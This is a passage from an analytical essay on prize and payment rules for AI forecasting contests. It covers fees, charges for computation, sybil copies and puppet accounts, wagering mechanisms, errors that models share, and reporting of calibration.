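A fee of 1 point per answer would give the same totals as subtracting the value of copying. At 2 points per answer, A would have 320, B 200 and D 140, while C would lose 200 and presumably stay out. A fee discourages filler more reliably than asking entrants to show restraint, but a fee that is too high also drives out useful generalists.

Charging agents for the computation they actually use would, on its own, favour copying, which uses almost none. If the charge for B's research is equivalent to 2.5 points per question, B is left with half a point per question and C, the copier, with a full point. The sponsor can avoid this by also subtracting the value of copying. B would then lose half a point per question and drop out, which is the right result for a buyer who pays for the computation and can see the crowd forecast for free.

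Metaculus subsidizes computation in its bot tournament with credits donated by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. This suits an organizer who wants to attract many developers and see how well their bots can forecast, but the results are little help in judging which bot gives the best value for money. No published contest seems to have tested a charge for computation.

### One operator with many agents

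A person entering a contest ten times has to make ten sets of forecasts, but an operator can copy a program. If C's operator enters ten copies and everyone's scores stay the same, the copies' share of the squared-sum prize rises from 7% to 42%. Subtracting the value of copying reduces all ten to zero, but it doesn't stop B's operator, whose agent has a real advantage. If the squared-sum prize is calculated after that subtraction, entering five copies of B would raise its share from 52% to 84%. In practice the increase would be smaller, because each copy's relative score would include comparisons with the other copies.

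Sempere and Lawsen describe another use of extra accounts, creating puppets that make deliberately bad forecasts. If an agent's score is average among ten entrants on a question and its operator adds nine puppets that each score 50 points worse, the agent's average margin over the others rises from 0 to 25. Honest rivals on that question benefit too, so the trick works best on questions that few of them answer. Scoring against a market price instead of the other entrants would prevent it, as long as the puppets can't move the price.

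Organizers mostly rely on rules that limit each person's entries. Metaculus's *Spring 2026 AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* allows each user one prize-eligible bot and requires developers to let Metaculus inspect their code. Metaculus's general competition rules void all the entries of anyone who enters more than once. These rules can stop one operator from entering copies of the same bot, if Metaculus detects them, but they don't stop twenty operators from building nearly identical bots on the same model.

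Foresight Arena has a weaker safeguard. It accepts one submission per blockchain address in each round, but anyone can create more addresses. An operator could enter twenty slightly different agents and later advertise only the one with the best record. That agent's record would be genuine but would mostly reflect luck.

#### Stakes that copies can't exploit

Lambert, Langford and colleagues (2008), in *Self-Financed Wagering Mechanisms for Forecasting*, designed a payment rule that makes copies pointless. Each participant puts up a stake m and receives

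payout = m × (1 + s − S)

where s is the participant's proper score, between 0 and 1, and S is the average score of all participants, weighted by their stakes. If three agents each stake $10 and score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, they receive $11, $10 and $9. If the first agent's operator divides the stake between two $5 accounts with the same forecast, each account receives $5.50, so the total is still $11.

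Lambert and colleagues call this property sybilproofness. They also prove that a group of accounts maximizes its expected total payout only if every account reports its true belief. An operator who runs puppet accounts with bad forecasts therefore loses more on them than the main account gains.

The rule doesn't prevent copying if agents can see one another's forecasts. An agent that copies the stake-weighted mean profits whenever the others disagree, for the same reason that copying the mean beats the average Brier score. Sealed forecasts, like those in Foresight Arena, would prevent this. Stakes also exclude developers who can't afford to lose money, and they give wealthy operators more influence if the sponsor weights forecasts by stake.

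#### Stakes that show where an agent has an advantage

Under Lambert and colleagues' rule, an agent that expects to beat the average should stake as much as it can, even if its expected advantage is tiny. Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, propose a rule for language models that makes the stake more informative:

payout = w × (s − b − c × w)

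Here w is the stake, s is the agent's score, b is a baseline calculated from the other agents' forecasts and stakes, and c is a constant the sponsor sets. Neither b nor c depends on the agent's forecast, so honesty is still optimal. The last term deducts more for each additional unit of stake, so the best stake is the agent's expected advantage over the baseline divided by 2c, or zero if the agent has no advantage.

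In the invented contest, with c set at 5, A would stake 1 unit per question, B 0.3 and C 0.1. Their expected totals would be 200, 90 and 10. D has no real advantage, so it would stake nothing if it knew that. A now finishes well ahead of B because the expected payout per question grows with the square of the advantage. The rule suits a buyer who needs a few questions answered well, and it doesn't penalize agents for skipping the rest. A buyer who needs every question answered would still need another incentive for questions on which no agent expects an advantage.

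In Luo and colleagues' experiments, language models learned to use their own internal states to decide how much to stake, and their forecasts were combined using the stakes as weights. The combined forecasts were about as good as those from methods that train a central system to choose the weights. The experiments, which used four question-answering benchmarks and one forecasting benchmark, show that models can learn to stake sensibly, but they provide no evidence about operators trying to exploit the rule for money.

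The formula appears to give operators a reason to enter copies. The charge c × w² rises faster than the stake, so splitting a stake equally between two accounts halves the total charge. In a large field, where one more account hardly changes the baseline, two copies of A could each stake 1 unit and earn 400 between them instead of 200. A sponsor using the rule would still need to verify operators' identities.

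### When copies make the same mistakes

Averaging can't remove errors that identical copies share, and agents from different companies may also share many errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave 568 settled Metaculus questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old models. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites for people. By the earlier formula for averaging, combining three forecasters cuts error variance by about 15% at a correlation of 0.77 and about 53% at 0.2.

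The 0.77 correlation probably overstates how many mistakes the models share. Spiro defines an error as the stated probability minus the outcome, and every forecaster on a question faces the same outcome. If two forecasters independently pick 40% or 60% at random for a series of fair coin flips, their errors have a correlation of 0.96, even though they share no reasoning. The figure for people comes from other research, so the gap between models and people may also reflect different questions.

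*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. They do so more often if each is accurate overall, or if they share a developer or base architecture. As models improve, another model may therefore add less to a group than its own accuracy suggests.

In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues at Mantic (2026) tested which combinations of models forecast best. They used 113 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus bot tournament and five models that all followed the same research process. They scored all 101 ways of allocating five forecasts among the models, with at most three from any one model. The best combination was two forecasts from a model trained specifically for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

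Aitchison and colleagues then removed each model in turn and found the best team without it. Removing Grok 4 lowered the team's score by about 1.7 points on Metaculus's baseline scale, although it was only the third most accurate model on its own. Removing GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because the other models could replace either one. The researchers chose and scored the teams on the same questions and gave no confidence intervals, so the exact values are uncertain. Still, the result suggests that a sponsor should pay more for a fifth forecast if it comes from a different kind of model than if it comes from one already used.

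Independence also matters for forecasts by conventional statistical models. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) examines the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's combined COVID-19 forecast. The combined forecast's error was 66% of a simple baseline's, barely better than the best single model's 67%. Many of the models belonged to a few families with nearly identical errors.

A sponsor could pay each agent according to how much worse the combined forecast would be without it, much as Numerai has rewarded models for what they add. Identical copies would earn almost nothing, because removing one would leave the others. But if GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro made similar forecasts, the rule would also pay them very little, even if the team needed one of them, and both operators might leave. A rival could also reduce an agent's earnings to almost nothing by entering a copy of it. These are inferences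 from the payment rule, not observed behaviour.

Shared errors are also a problem for rules that use other agents' forecasts as the standard. *WOMAC* (2025), a proposal for contest design, shows that scoring entrants against the true probabilities, unlike scoring them against yes-or-no outcomes, would reward honesty under a wide range of beliefs, even when only the top scorer wins. A sponsor can't observe the true probabilities, so it would have to estimate them. If it based the estimate on the entrants' forecasts, many similar agents could pull the estimate towards their shared error.

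### Reporting calibration beside the score

Two agents with nearly the same Brier score can be useful to different buyers. In Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's simulation, one artificial agent scored 0.1945 and another 0.1960. The first had better resolution (0.065 against 0.059) but about twice the calibration error (0.011 against 0.005). A buyer with a long record of the first agent's forecasts could correct its probabilities and get more information from it than from the second. A buyer who must use the stated probabilities uncorrected would find the two about equally good, but might prefer the second if the buyer's decisions depend on a probability threshold.

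Publishing calibration shows this difference and reveals which agents have good resolution but are overconfident. Rewarding calibration directly would encourage agents to forecast the base rate every time. It is therefore safer to report calibration and resolution separately and base the reward on a proper score.

The calibration figure is also unreliable when it is based on few forecasts. When an evaluator sorts forecasts into ten groups spread evenly across the probability scale, chance alone gives a perfectly calibrated agent a calibration error of about 0.005 on 350 questions, 0.008 on 200 and 0.04 on 40. The second simulated agent's error was therefore about what a perfectly calibrated agent would get. An evaluator could detect serious overconfidence from B's 200 answers, but would get only a rough indication from A's 40 and learn almost nothing from D's five. A sponsor who needs calibrated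 probabilities from a specialist could ask it to answer more questions in its own field and pay for those answers by score.
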